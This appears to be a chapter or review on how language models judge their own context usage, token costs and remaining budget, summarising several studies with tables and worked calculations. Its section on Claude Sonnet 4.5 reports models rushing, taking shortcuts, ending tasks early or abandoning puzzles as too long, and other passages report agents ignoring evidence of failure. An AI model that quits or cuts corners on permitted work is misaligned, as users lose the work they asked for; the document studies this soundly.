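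A small percentage error in a model's estimate of the tokens it has used can produce a much larger one in its estimate of the tokens remaining. If a model has used 160,000 of 200,000 tokens and estimates 176,000, its estimate is 10% too high. Subtracting that estimate from 200,000 leaves 24,000 tokens instead of 40,000, which is 40% too low.

A model that overestimates how much room it has left may start something it can't finish. Anthropic's software rejects a request whose input alone exceeds the context window. If a recent Claude model reaches the limit while writing, the answer stops there. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages instead, and *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) warns that researchers using such interfaces may not notice. A model that underestimates how much room it has left summarises material it could have kept, skips checks or declares the job finished.

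### Estimates with and without a display

*LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* tests whether models can judge the size of their context, and what changes when they get a display that is part of a system named VISTA (Visible Internal State for Tool Agents). The researchers cut off each of 29 agent runs just before the agent first chose to move material out of its context. They removed everything that mentioned token counts and shortened the longest transcripts to 100,000 tokens.

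In separate requests, four models then estimated the size of the whole transcript, estimated the size of single blocks (a block is one message), and judged which of two blocks was larger. For these comparisons, the table covers only pairs in which the larger block was less than twice the size of the smaller. The researchers repeated the questions with VISTA's list of block sizes at the top of the prompt. Each cell gives the result without the list, then with it.

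| Model | Median error, whole transcript | Median error, single block | Larger block identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% → 0% | 37% → 2% | 67% → 83% |
| GLM-5 | 48% → 0% | 35% → 0% | 73% → 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44% → 0% | 28% → 0% | 75% → 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% → 0% | 24% → 0% | 68% → 100% |

Errors of this size make an estimate useless for planning. With 100,000 tokens in the context and a limit of 128,000, a 43% underestimate implies room for 71,000 more tokens when there is room for only 28,000. A 43% overestimate implies that the context is already over the limit. The estimates also had almost no correlation with the true sizes, so a user couldn't correct them with a multiplier, which would work in the example of the halved estimates.

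All four models estimated the whole transcript less accurately than single blocks. If they had added up estimates for each block, the total should have been more accurate than its parts, because errors in opposite directions would have partly cancelled out. They probably judged the total from a general impression of length. They chose between similar blocks better than chance, so they could compare sizes to some extent.

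The scoring used one tokenizer for all four models, which could inflate the measured error for a model whose own tokenizer divides text differently. This mismatch might explain part of the errors, but hardly an error of 84%. A useful comparison would be a program that estimates the token count by dividing the number of characters by four, since it needs no language model.

The fall to zero shows that the models can read the sizes given in the prompt. A model could copy the total or, at most, add up a column of numbers. Under the criteria for introspection described earlier, such an answer is accurate but fails on internality, because the model gets the information from text that the harness wrote. The paper describes the display as proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are. The term fits the purpose of the information better than its source, since the harness does the counting.

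Falsifying the displayed token count would directly test whether a model has its own count or only reads the display. If the harness listed 40,000 tokens for a transcript of 90,000, a model with a reliable count of its own could report the mismatch, while one that only reads the display would repeat 40,000. Models also make errors when the sizes are displayed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mistakenly picked the smaller of two blocks 17% of the time, and GLM-5 did so 12% of the time.

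### What the display changes in an agent's work

In normal use, VISTA refreshes the display after every tool result. The display lists each block's approximate size, age and status, and the remaining budget. The agent can archive a block, which replaces it with a short summary and the location of a file holding the exact text, which the agent can read later. When the context exceeds its limit, the harness blocks all other tools until the agent has made room.

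In one run, the display marked an exported inbox as the largest item in the context. The agent archived it, carried on with a shorter context, and later read back the exact text for its final step.

The researchers removed one part at a time to separate the effect of the display from that of the archive. The table gives results for Gemini 3 Flash on the same 75 tasks, with a limit of 128,000 tokens.

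| Version | Tasks solved | Times archived | Times read back | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full VISTA | 38 | 69 | 105 | 2.86 million |
| Archive but no display | 28 | 255 | 57 | 5.25 million |

Without the display, the agent archived almost four times as often but read back about half as much, and it used nearly twice as many tokens. It evidently archived many blocks without knowing which ones would free the most space. Rewording the instructions or changing the display's layout made little difference, so the benefit seems to come from the information the display provides.

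Knowing the size of each block can help an agent free space without archiving blocks it still needs. Suppose a context of 20 blocks is 10,000 tokens over its limit. One block holds 10,000 tokens that the agent won't need again, and each of the other 19 holds 2,000 tokens that it will. An agent that knows the sizes archives only the large block, while one that archives blocks in random order will have archived 4.25 needed blocks on average by the time it has freed enough space.

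The paper proves a lower bound for agents with partial information. Let n be the number of blocks, κ the ratio of the large block's size to that of the others, and I the information, in bits, that the agent has about which block is large. The expected number of needed blocks it archives is at least

κ × [1 − (I + 1) / log₂((n − κ)/κ)],

or zero if the expression is negative. For the example, with n = 20, κ = 5 and no information, the bound is about 1.8. It approaches κ as the number of blocks grows. The proof counts every needed block as one the agent must later restore. The real agent without a display read back less, so it probably finished many tasks without evidence it had put away.

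The evidence that the display raises task success is weaker than the evidence that it changes archiving. Each version attempted each task once. If the display had no effect, two independent sets of 75 attempts would still differ by ten or more successes about one time in ten. But the display also helped on two other benchmarks, where the agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Success rose from 50.0% to 58.0% on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult web research, and from 68.5% to 73.3% on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks.

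### Whether training improves unaided estimates

In the same paper, researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to manage its context during research tasks. As its success rate rose, it also got better at recognising, without a display, when its context needed managing. The reward did not include the accuracy of these judgements, so the improvement was a by-product of learning to do the tasks. With the display, the model judged this well from the start.

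It is easier for a model to recognise that it is time to clear space than to name a token count. It may improve at this simply by learning, over thousands of similar searches, that the context is usually nearly full after a certain number of results. That would be useful, but it might fail if the results became longer or shorter.

The task scores partly support this worry. On BrowseComp-Plus, the untrained model answered 13.3% of questions correctly without VISTA and 20.0% with it. Training on BrowseComp-Plus questions raised the score with VISTA to 31.3%, while training on GAIA raised it only to 21.3%. Most of what the model learned from GAIA about managing its context therefore did not carry over to BrowseComp-Plus.

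### Hints placed in the text

*Context Language Models* describes a simpler test. The researchers gave three models the same 50 inputs of various lengths, asked how many tokens the context held, and compared the answers with the providers' counts. On longer inputs, the models kept giving the same few values, such as 6,200, 9,800 or 10,400 tokens. A model that gives the same value for many different lengths isn't measuring them, even if the value looks exact. The researchers suspect that the values come from token counts in the training text.

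Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to underestimate the length of its context, and GPT-5.4 gave the most accurate estimates of the three. An agent that underestimates this length is more likely to run out of space than to stop early, as long as it has the correct window size.

The researchers then inserted a hint a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the input, stating the token count up to that point. The hints made the estimates more accurate, and later hints helped more. A later hint leaves less text to estimate, so the estimates can become more accurate even if the model judges length no better. Suppose a model always misjudges the length of text not covered by a hint by 40%. On an input of 40,000 tokens, it will be off by 16,000 with no hint, 12,000 with a hint at 25%, 8,000 at 50%, and 4,000 at 75%.

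Models can also act on such figures. In another experiment in the paper, the researchers added one sentence telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to shorten its context whenever it passed 16,000, 24,000 or 32,000 tokens, and the model adjusted when it did so. Every tool result stated the current size, so the model did not have to estimate it. The paper's own system similarly reminds the model 2,048 tokens before the limit. The researchers describe such hints as a temporary aid until models can judge their context themselves or look up the count with a tool.

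### Which models receive the figures

Users can often see how full the context window is when the model can't. The developer hesreallyhim writes in *context-awareness* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, shows this figure to the user but doesn't pass it on to the model. The developer's plugin adds the percentage of the context used to the text the model receives, along with the rate of use and an estimate of how many tool calls are left.

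The Anthropic display described at the start for Claude Sonnet 5 was introduced with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The software gives the total window size in the standing instructions and adds updates after each tool call. In October 2025, Anthropic compared a model without this information to a contestant in a cooking show without a clock, and wrote that it had trained the 4.5 models to use the figures to keep working until the very end.

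An earlier 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation listed Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 among the models that receive these figures, but the current version lists only the two 4.5 models, so Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.2 do not receive them. Developers can instead give some newer models a budget for a whole task, although *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) found that telling coding agents their token cap did not improve their results.

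### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and early stopping

The best-known case of a model misjudging its remaining room involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models that receive the figures. Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, for the model in September 2025. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, wrote for the company that the model's behaviour had forced it to rethink Devin's design, and that one of the surprises was how the model managed its context window. Kellogg (2025), in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible*, summarized Cognition's longer account the same day, writing that the model is aware of its context length and "will aggressively summarize near the end".

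*The model that learned to worry*, a blog post by fischerafael, gives a more detailed, second-hand version of Cognition's account. As the model neared what it estimated to be the end of its window, it rushed, took shortcuts and ended tasks too soon. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Cognition worked around this by turning on the model's 1-million-token window, then in beta, but capping use at 200,000 tokens, so that the model would estimate that it had plenty of room left.

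Anthropic's documentation from that time suggests why this could work. Turning on the larger window changed the total stated in the model's instructions from 200,000 tokens to 1 million. A model that had used 150,000 tokens would read that it had 850,000 left instead of 50,000. The cap kept the usable room the same as before and let Cognition avoid the higher rates Anthropic charged for requests above 200,000 tokens. The workaround therefore suggests that the model rushed because of its estimate of the remaining room, not because of a real shortage.

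This is a developer's observation, without a count of how often the model stopped early or a controlled comparison. It is unclear whether Devin's requests included the usage figures. If they did, the model had the correct number in its context and still got it wrong or ignored it.

Anthropic has reported the same tendency and calls it "context anxiety", a label for behaviour that needn't imply any feeling. An Anthropic engineer building a harness for long programming jobs found the tendency so strong in Sonnet 4.5 that compaction was not enough. The harness had to clear the context completely and start a new agent with notes from the previous one.

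Results from a controlled study are more mixed. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles that needed between 7 and 4,095 moves. The puzzles all fitted within the models' token limits. Other models read the six models' reasoning and looked for statements that the task was too long or too complex to finish. The table gives the share of each model's failures in which it gave up for one of these reasons.

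| Model | Failures from giving up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Sonnet 4.5 ranks near the bottom, but the study used single-prompt puzzles. The developers saw the behaviour late in long jobs, when much of the window was full. The study doesn't test that situation, so its results don't necessarily contradict their reports.

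Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the behaviour to poor token estimates. When they asked the models afterwards how many tokens their solutions had required, models that had made such statements overestimated by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. This is weak evidence of a cause because the estimates came after the solutions. A model that has just described a puzzle as too long may give a high number to be consistent, or may estimate what a complete solution would have taken. Training one model on correct solutions without such statements cut the behaviour by more than half, so developers can remove at least part of it through training.

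Anthropic's experience with its next models supports this. The engineer found that Claude Opus 4.5 had largely lost the tendency, dropped the fresh starts and ran each job as one continuous session with automatic compaction. This is also one developer's report, and no comparable test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 appears to have been published. Agents can also stop early for reasons unrelated to the context window. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), two agents that could check their token, computing and time budgets at any moment both finished with more than half of their money for tokens unspent.

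## Forecasting the cost of a task before starting it

An agent fixing a bug may write only a few thousand tokens yet can be billed for millions. Most of the difference is text the model has already read, because the harness resends the conversation with every call. The cost therefore depends heavily on the number of calls, which nobody knows before the work begins.

### How the bill builds up

Providers charge different rates for different kinds of token. Fresh input is text that the model processes for the first time. Cached input is text from an earlier call, and providers discount it heavily because they have kept the results of processing it. Output, which includes reasoning and tool commands, costs the most per token. Anthropic also charges separately for writing text into the cache.

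Suppose the first call reads L tokens, and each call then adds g tokens to the context, made up of the model's own output and the results of its tools. The second call reads L + g tokens, the third L + 2g, and the nth L + (n − 1)g. The total input over n calls is the sum of these:

nL + g n(n − 1)/2.

In an invented example, the first call reads L = 10,000 tokens and each later call reads g = 2,000 more than the one before. In total, 20 calls read 200,000 + 380,000 = 580,000 tokens, and 40 calls read 400,000 + 1,560,000 = 1.96 million. A model that expects 20 calls when the job takes 40 underestimates the input by a factor of 3.4, even if it is right about L and g. It underestimates the output by only a factor of two, because output grows in proportion to the number of calls.

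*Context Has a Price* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) converts token counts into cost with the formula U + cC + pO. U, C and O are the numbers of fresh input, cached input and output tokens, and c and p are the prices of cached input and output relative to fresh input. In the price lists it cites, c is between 0.025 and 0.1 and p is between 5 and 6. The table applies the formula to the example, with c = 0.1, p = 5 and a price of $5 per million fresh input tokens. It assumes that each call writes 400 tokens of output and that the cache holds everything the previous call read.

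| | 20 calls | 40 calls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total input | 580,000 | 1,960,000 | 3.4 |
| Fresh input | 48,000 | 88,000 | 1.8 |
| Cached input | 532,000 | 1,872,000 | 3.5 |
| Output | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2.0 |
| Cost | $0.71 | $1.78 | 2.5 |

Caching thus softens the effect of a wrong number of calls on the bill, because the tokens that multiply fastest are also the cheapest.

Real sessions have the same structure. According to *TraceLab* (2026), which analyses everyday use of coding agents, the average Claude Code call reads 194,361 tokens of earlier context, adds 8,479 and writes 690. The median addition is only 857 tokens, so a few calls bring in most of the new text. The formula's constant g is therefore a simplification. The timing of a large addition also matters. By an exact rule that Ouyang and colleagues derive, a 10,000-token file added to the context with 30 calls remaining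 adds 300,000 input tokens.

Benchmark tasks are smaller. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) reports a median of 42 calls and about 350 added tokens per turn for 2026 models on software repairs. A session with those values adds 14,350 tokens to its starting context by the last call, but these account for about 300,000 tokens of input because the model rereads them on each later call.

Yang and colleagues also priced 8,058 real sessions, in which 95.6% of the input came from the cache. Cached input made up 61% of the bill, fresh input 28% and output 11%. Even a perfect forecast of the agent's output would therefore predict only about a ninth of the cost.

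### Asking the agent for a forecast

Bai and colleagues tested whether agents can forecast their own token use. The eight models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. The tasks were the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs with tests that check the fix. Each model attempted every task four times and made three separate forecasts of the tokens it would need.

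When forecasting, the agent could use its usual tools to search the repository, read files and run existing tests, but it was instructed not to change the code. It then reported the expected input, output and total tokens, its confidence and a breakdown by phase of the work. The prompt included one worked example, which ended with a forecast of 1,250,000 input and 18,500 output tokens. It also included an instruction not to round, so an exact-looking forecast in this experiment doesn't show that the agent estimated carefully.

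The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. A straight-line correction of those forecasts would explain only about 15% of the variation between tasks. For input tokens, the highest correlation was Kimi K2's 0.38. Every other model had a lower correlation for input than for output, as the formula would suggest. Correlations rose with each generation of Sonnet. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Coder did about as well as the best models, while Gemini 3 Pro did much worse on both input and output.

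All eight models also tended to underestimate both kinds. The input forecasts were worse, staying within a narrow range even when actual use ran into the millions. This could happen if a model underestimates the number of calls, or if it counts each file only once when later calls will read it again. The worked example may have contributed to the second mistake, since its explanation lists files, test runs and edits but not the number of calls or the repeated reading.

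The example did not cause the bias, however. Bai and colleagues repeated the test on Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the only models that still followed the instructions consistently without it. The underestimates became more severe, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

Forecasting also used many tokens, because inspecting a repository takes many calls. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on a forecast as on the task itself. Sonnet 4.5 used 0.32 times as many on a forecast as on the task, and GPT-5.2 used less than 0.06 times as many. The models that used the most tokens on forecasts did not forecast best. Forecasting 100 tasks with Sonnet 4.5 takes about as many tokens as doing 32 of them. To make up for this, the forecasts would have to prevent at least that much wasted work, which would be difficult with a correlation of 0.39.

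Bai and colleagues argue that an agent has privileged access to what drives its cost, including the structure of the repository and the tools it would call. These are not privileged by the definition used earlier, since any program with the same tools could inspect them. The model's own working habits are a better candidate, and they greatly affect token use. On the same tasks, Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens on average than GPT-5. The models' ranking by token use was much the same on the 230 tasks that all of them solved and the 100 that none did.

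But a model's training text is unlikely to describe those habits. The experiment also didn't have a second model forecast the same runs, so it can't show whether the agents forecast their own runs better than another model would.

### How much of the error is unavoidable

A forecast can fail because the model judges badly, or because the cost isn't settled until the work is under way. Repeated runs of the same task help separate these causes. The most expensive of four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the thirtyfold difference mentioned at the start was an extreme case. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, a single run differs from the task's long-run average by about a quarter, and an average of four runs by about an eighth.

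This much randomness can't explain a correlation as low as 0.39. If the tasks differed from one another only as much as repeated runs of one task do, a forecaster who knew every task's long-run average would still reach a correlation of √(1/(1 + ¼)), or about 0.9, with the averages of four runs. The real tasks probably differed more, since the task that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Randomness can't explain the consistent underestimation either, because multiplying every forecast by the same factor would remove most of it.

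Poor self-knowledge explains only part of the remaining gap. Some of what determines a task's average token use may not be apparent until the agent tries a repair and a test fails. In Bai and colleagues' data, the runs that used more tokens contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files, and inspecting the repository beforehand may give little warning of this. Most models also used more tokens on the tasks that no model solved, so forecasting token use partly depends on forecasting whether the agent will fail.

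A task's apparent difficulty doesn't reliably predict its token use either. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each repair. The rank correlation between these estimates and the tokens used (Kendall's τ) was 0.32, which means that, ignoring ties, the two measures put about two pairs of tasks in three in the same order. Of the repairs rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average repair rated at over an hour. A model that predicts its token use from how hard the work looks, as GPT-5 may have done with durations, will often be wrong. However, the ratings describe human work, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that a model's token use is unpredictable.

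Token use varies between runs even when a model only answers a question, without tools. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, ran the same competition mathematics problems six times each on GPT-5.2, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the run with the most reasoning tokens used 2.6 times as many as the run with the fewest, and in the worst case it used 9.7 times as many. The standard deviation averaged 29% of a problem's mean, so they conclude that even a perfect predictor would be off by at least that much on average. For a bell-shaped spread, the minimum average absolute error would be nearer 23%.

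Using the length of the prompt to predict the cost barely improved on always predicting the model's average cost. Using the costs of the five most similar past questions reduced the error by 23%, so the content of a question carries some information about its cost.

Agents add another source of variation, because each tool result can change the next step. Chen and Shi (2026) report in *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* that one task took between 7 and 18 turns in the same set-up. The figures come from a company that sells context-compression software and are based on a small number of runs. With the invented example's values, 7 calls would use 112,000 input tokens and 18 would use 486,000, so 2.6 times as many calls would require 4.3 times as much input.

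### Forecasts by newer models

Ouyang and colleagues repeated this kind of forecast on 144 SWE-bench Verified tasks with six other models. Five are newer than the earlier eight, and one, Llama 3.2 3B, is older. Each agent again inspected the repository before estimating its total token use. The table compares the mean absolute error of these estimates, in thousands of tokens, with the error from always predicting the median of the same model's past runs.

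| Model | Own forecast | Median of past runs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 152 | 179 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 139 | 171 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 164 | 193 | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 195 | 232 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 221 | 284 | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 265 | 302 | 12% |

All six models did better than the constant answer without having seen any past runs, so their forecasts contain information about the tasks, but the gain is modest. GPT-5.4's error was 32% of its average consumption, compared with 38% for the constant answer. If its runs vary about as much as those of the older models, even a perfect forecast of each task's average would miss single runs by roughly a quarter, so much of the 32% would be unavoidable. A predictor trained on past runs did only slightly better than GPT-5.4 (30%) and worse than Claude Opus 4.6.

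A small error can also mean that the tasks were easy to forecast. On questions about long documents, GPT-5.4's forecasts were off by only 4% of average consumption, but giving the same forecast every time was off by only 6%. On questions that required searching an encyclopedia, the errors were 69% and 84%.

These results don't show how much forecasting has improved since Bai and colleagues' experiment, because the two studies use different measures. The absolute errors also don't show whether the newer models still underestimate. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and their forecasts might be better or worse at higher ones. Nobody appears to have published such forecasts for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

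### From tokens to money

A correct token forecast can still lead to a wrong cost estimate if it doesn't separate fresh input from cached input. The worked example in Bai and colleagues' prompt gives one figure for all input. Chen and Shi give Claude Sonnet's prices per million tokens as $3 for fresh input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. At those rates, the example's 1,250,000 input and 18,500 output tokens cost $4.03 if all the input is fresh and $0.82 if 95% of it comes from the cache.

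How much the cache supplies depends on the harness and the pace of work as well as the model. In one company's use of Claude Opus, described in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), 99.3% of input tokens came from the cache, which reduced the bill by 88.6%. *NatureBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks coding agents to match published scientific results, shows how loosely tokens and money are related:

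| Model | Input tokens per run | Output tokens per run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10.79 million | 43,600 | $4.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.03 million | 87,600 | $16.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.25 million | 179,300 | $21.65 |

Claude Opus 4.6 read fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 but cost four times as much. Opus 4.7 read 2.7 times as many tokens as Opus 4.6 but cost 1.3 times as much, probably because more of its input came from the cache.

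Using fewer tokens can raise the bill. A provider can reuse cached processing only up to the first change in the text. Suppose a harness deletes an old tool result of 1,000 tokens that has 5,000 tokens after it, and cached input costs a tenth as much as fresh input. The model must process those 5,000 tokens again, which adds the cost of 4,500 fresh tokens. Each later call saves the cost of 1,000 cached tokens, or 100 fresh ones, so it takes 45 more calls to recover the added cost.

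Yang and colleagues measured how editing the context affects cost, using a common method that replaces all but the latest ten tool results with placeholders. On 201 repair tasks, the method would have reduced the costs of two Qwen models by 19% and 25% if cached input had no discount. With cached input at a tenth of the price, the method raised their costs by 116% and 87%. A forecaster who knew the exact number of tokens, but not when the harness would edit the context, could easily predict a saving when the cost would actually rise.

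Price lists alone are also a poor guide. Chen and colleagues compared eight reasoning models on nine sets of questions, without caching. In 21.8% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower listed price cost more. The listed price of a million input tokens plus a million output tokens is $3.50 for Gemini 3 Flash and $15.75 for GPT-5.2, yet running all the questions cost $643 with Gemini 3 Flash and $527 with GPT-5.2. These reversals occurred mainly because some models generated many more reasoning tokens than others. Excluding the cost of reasoning tokens reduced the number of reversals by 70%.

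Even researchers can make mistakes when converting token counts to costs. Bai and colleagues list GPT-5's cached input price as a tenth of the normal input rate, but their printed cost formula uses a fifth. If they applied the formula as printed, they doubled the cached-input part of GPT-5's calculated cost, though this would not affect the token forecasts.

A model asked for a price in dollars has to combine all these quantities with prices that may have changed since its training. It is safer to ask for the expected number of calls and tokens of each kind, and let the harness apply current prices. This also makes a wrong forecast easier to diagnose, because the log shows whether the agent made more calls than expected, read more text in each one or lost its cache.

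## Estimating the remaining cost and recognising failure along the way

A forecast made before the work begins can't use what the agent learns later, for example that its first repair failed a test. The agent needs to revise its estimate as it works and give a range that reflects what is still uncertain. Sometimes it can't finish with the resources it has left, and any figure for how much more it will use would mislead the user.

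*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines budget awareness as an agent's ability to estimate, partway through a task, what resources it still needs and whether it can still finish. It distinguishes the internal budget, which is the tokens the model uses, from the external budget, which is the resources the agent's actions commit, such as money, time or storage space. A purchasing agent may write only 200 tokens to order 10,000 cables, but the order ties up cash and shelf space for weeks.

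### Replaying a recorded run

Lin and colleagues let an agent work without enforcing a limit and record each turn, the resources it used and the final outcome. They then cut the record off after each turn except the last, give it back to the same model in a separate request, and ask about the rest of the run. The request states the limit and what each completed turn used. The model must answer with either a range for the resources still needed or the word "impossible". A run of ten turns yields nine answers, which the researchers compare with what the rest of the run used and whether it succeeded within the limit. They chose replay because asking during the run would add tokens for estimating to those used for the task.

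The experiment has four environments:

- Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes two boxes onto targets on a small grid, and a wrong push can be irreversible. The limit is 2,500 tokens.
- Search-R1 poses questions that need several searches. The limit is 3,500 tokens.
- SWE-bench consists of software repairs like those in the forecasting experiments, with up to 160 turns for each.
- Warehouse simulates an electronics distributor, using real sales data. The agent orders, ships and finances goods under limits on spending, time and storage.

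The token counts include only the new text in each turn, so the estimates leave out the model's rereading of earlier history, which makes a task's total token use so hard to forecast. Warehouse has no natural point of success, so the researchers gave each recorded run a cash target and a set of limits, chosen so that half the runs met them.

If a successful run has R tokens remaining, a range from L to H that contains R scores 1 − (H − L)/R, or zero if that is negative. A range that misses R scores zero, as does "impossible". If 1,000 tokens truly remain, the scores are:

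| Answer | Contains 1,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 950 to 1,050 | Yes | 0.9 |
| 800 to 1,300 | Yes | 0.5 |
| 400 to 1,500 | Yes | 0 |
| 500 to 900 | No | 0 |
| "Impossible" | | 0 |

This rule favours narrow ranges. Suppose a model's central estimate has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 300 tokens. Its average score is highest with ranges about 460 tokens wide, which contain the true value only 56% of the time. Ranges that contained it 90% of the time would be almost 1,000 tokens wide and score close to zero. The prompt also called for ranges as tight as possible and gave no confidence level. A low hit rate here is therefore weaker evidence of bad calibration than it would be for ranges given with 90% confidence.

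### Results for five models

The models were Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with reasoning set to low or turned off. Each completed 64 runs on SWE-bench and 128 in each of the other environments.

Each cell of the table gives three percentages: the tasks solved, the feasibility score and the hit rate. The hit rate is the share of answers on successful runs that gave a range containing the true remaining cost. The feasibility score measures how well a model distinguished runs that would succeed from runs that would fail. It is the average of the F1 scores for "feasible" and "impossible" answers. The F1 score for "impossible" is twice the number of correct "impossible" answers, divided by the sum of the number of times the model gave that answer and the number of times it should have. If half the cases are feasible, a model that always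 answers "feasible" gets a feasibility score of 33%.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72 / 51 / 30 | 76 / 41 / 23 | 56 / 46 / 46 | – / 63 / 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69 / 38 / 22 | 71 / 33 / 37 | 52 / 54 / 45 | – / 65 / 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69 / 58 / 23 | 54 / 25 / 21 | 39 / 62 / 9 | – / 67 / 50 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58 / 40 / 44 | 68 / 38 / 21 | 35 / 41 / 36 | – / 63 / 25 |
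| Qwen3-235B | 33 / 35 / 7 | 35 / 24 / 0 | 7 / 13 / 11 | – / 61 / 17 |

The model that solved the most tasks was often not the best estimator. On SWE-bench, Opus solved the most tasks, Gemini was best at judging feasibility, and GPT-5.2 gave the most ranges that contained the true value. On Search-R1, Sonnet, Gemini and GPT-5.2 never correctly answered "impossible", although most of these runs were too short to give them much opportunity for a warning. The paper also reports average scores for the ranges, but some of these averages are inconsistent with its scoring rule. Gemini's average on Sokoban is 0.313, although only 8.8% of its ranges contained the true value and no range can score above 1.

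Lin and colleagues summarize the gap between solving and estimating with a correlation of about 0.35, but they attach this number to three different pairs of variables. They give it for task success and the hit rate in the introduction, for task success and feasibility prediction in the results section, and for the hit rate and feasibility prediction further on. When calculated from the 15 combinations of model and environment that have a success rate, these correlations are 0.44, 0.45 and 0.35 respectively, so the published figure fits only the last pair, which doesn't include task success.

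The correlations with success also depend heavily on single data points. Without Qwen's Sokoban runs, in which it solved only 7% of the puzzles, the correlation between success and feasibility prediction falls from 0.45 to 0.13. The data support the claim that a good agent can be a poor estimator, but there are too few points to establish how strongly the two abilities are related.

### Optimism and late warnings

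The paper tests four possible reasons for poor estimates: the models lack the ability, they are biased towards low estimates, they don't update their estimates, or they recognise failure too late.

In all twenty combinations of model and environment, when the predicted range missed the actual remaining cost, it was more often too low than too high. This held at every stage of the run, though one figure caption limits it to most models. Within an environment, weaker models tended to be more optimistic. But these results include predictions on failing runs, where the remaining cost is what the agent used before it stopped, not what it would have needed to finish. If an agent repeats itself without making progress until it reaches its limit, almost any sensible estimate will look too low. Some of the optimism about cost may therefore be a failure to predict that the run would fail.

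The models tended to recognise failure late. On failing runs, more than 70% of their answers still treated the task as feasible after 60% of the budget had been used, and this share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because the researchers label a run by its recorded ending. If six out of ten continuations from a given point would succeed, "feasible" is the better answer, but it counts as wrong whenever the recorded run is one of the four that would fail.

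Studies of other agents also found that doubt came late or had little effect. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge coding runs at three points during each run. The models' confidence fell about equally for runs that succeeded and runs that failed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In most of them, the record already contained enough evidence to justify stopping, but no agent used it. Agents noticed the problem in a third of the runs but never fully undid it.

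A model's activations may indicate failure before its behaviour does. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of three small open models as they played a crafting game and shopped on a simulated website. In most cases, the probes predicted failure from the first round at least as well as a predictor based on visible behaviour did two or three rounds later. Like the probes for output length, these show that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model can report it.

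### Whether estimates improve during the work

Lin and colleagues tested whether models update their estimates by comparing feasibility scores for the first turn with scores for all turns. Gemini's score on Sokoban was 21.9 points higher over all turns, while Qwen's on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower. They conclude that estimates change as the work proceeds but don't always become more accurate.

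These scores can differ even if a model never changes its answer, because longer runs contribute more questions to the score for all turns. Suppose half the runs succeed and yield two questions each, while the other half fail and yield ten each. A model that always answers "feasible" scores 33% on the first question and 14% across all questions. The share of "feasible" answers drops near the end of failing runs, which is better evidence that the models update their answers.

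Comparing the models' estimates with a simple extrapolation is a stricter test. Warehouse has a fixed number of turns, so a program can multiply the average amount used per turn by the number of turns left. If an agent has spent $200,000 in 4 of 12 turns, the program predicts another $400,000. With the midpoint of each range taken as the estimate, the models were usually more accurate than the program for storage, especially early on. For spending, the results were mixed. The simulated warehouse starts empty, and goods take weeks to make and ship, so storage use in the first few turns is a poor guide to later use. A model can predict this from the rules of the simulation, without any information about itself.

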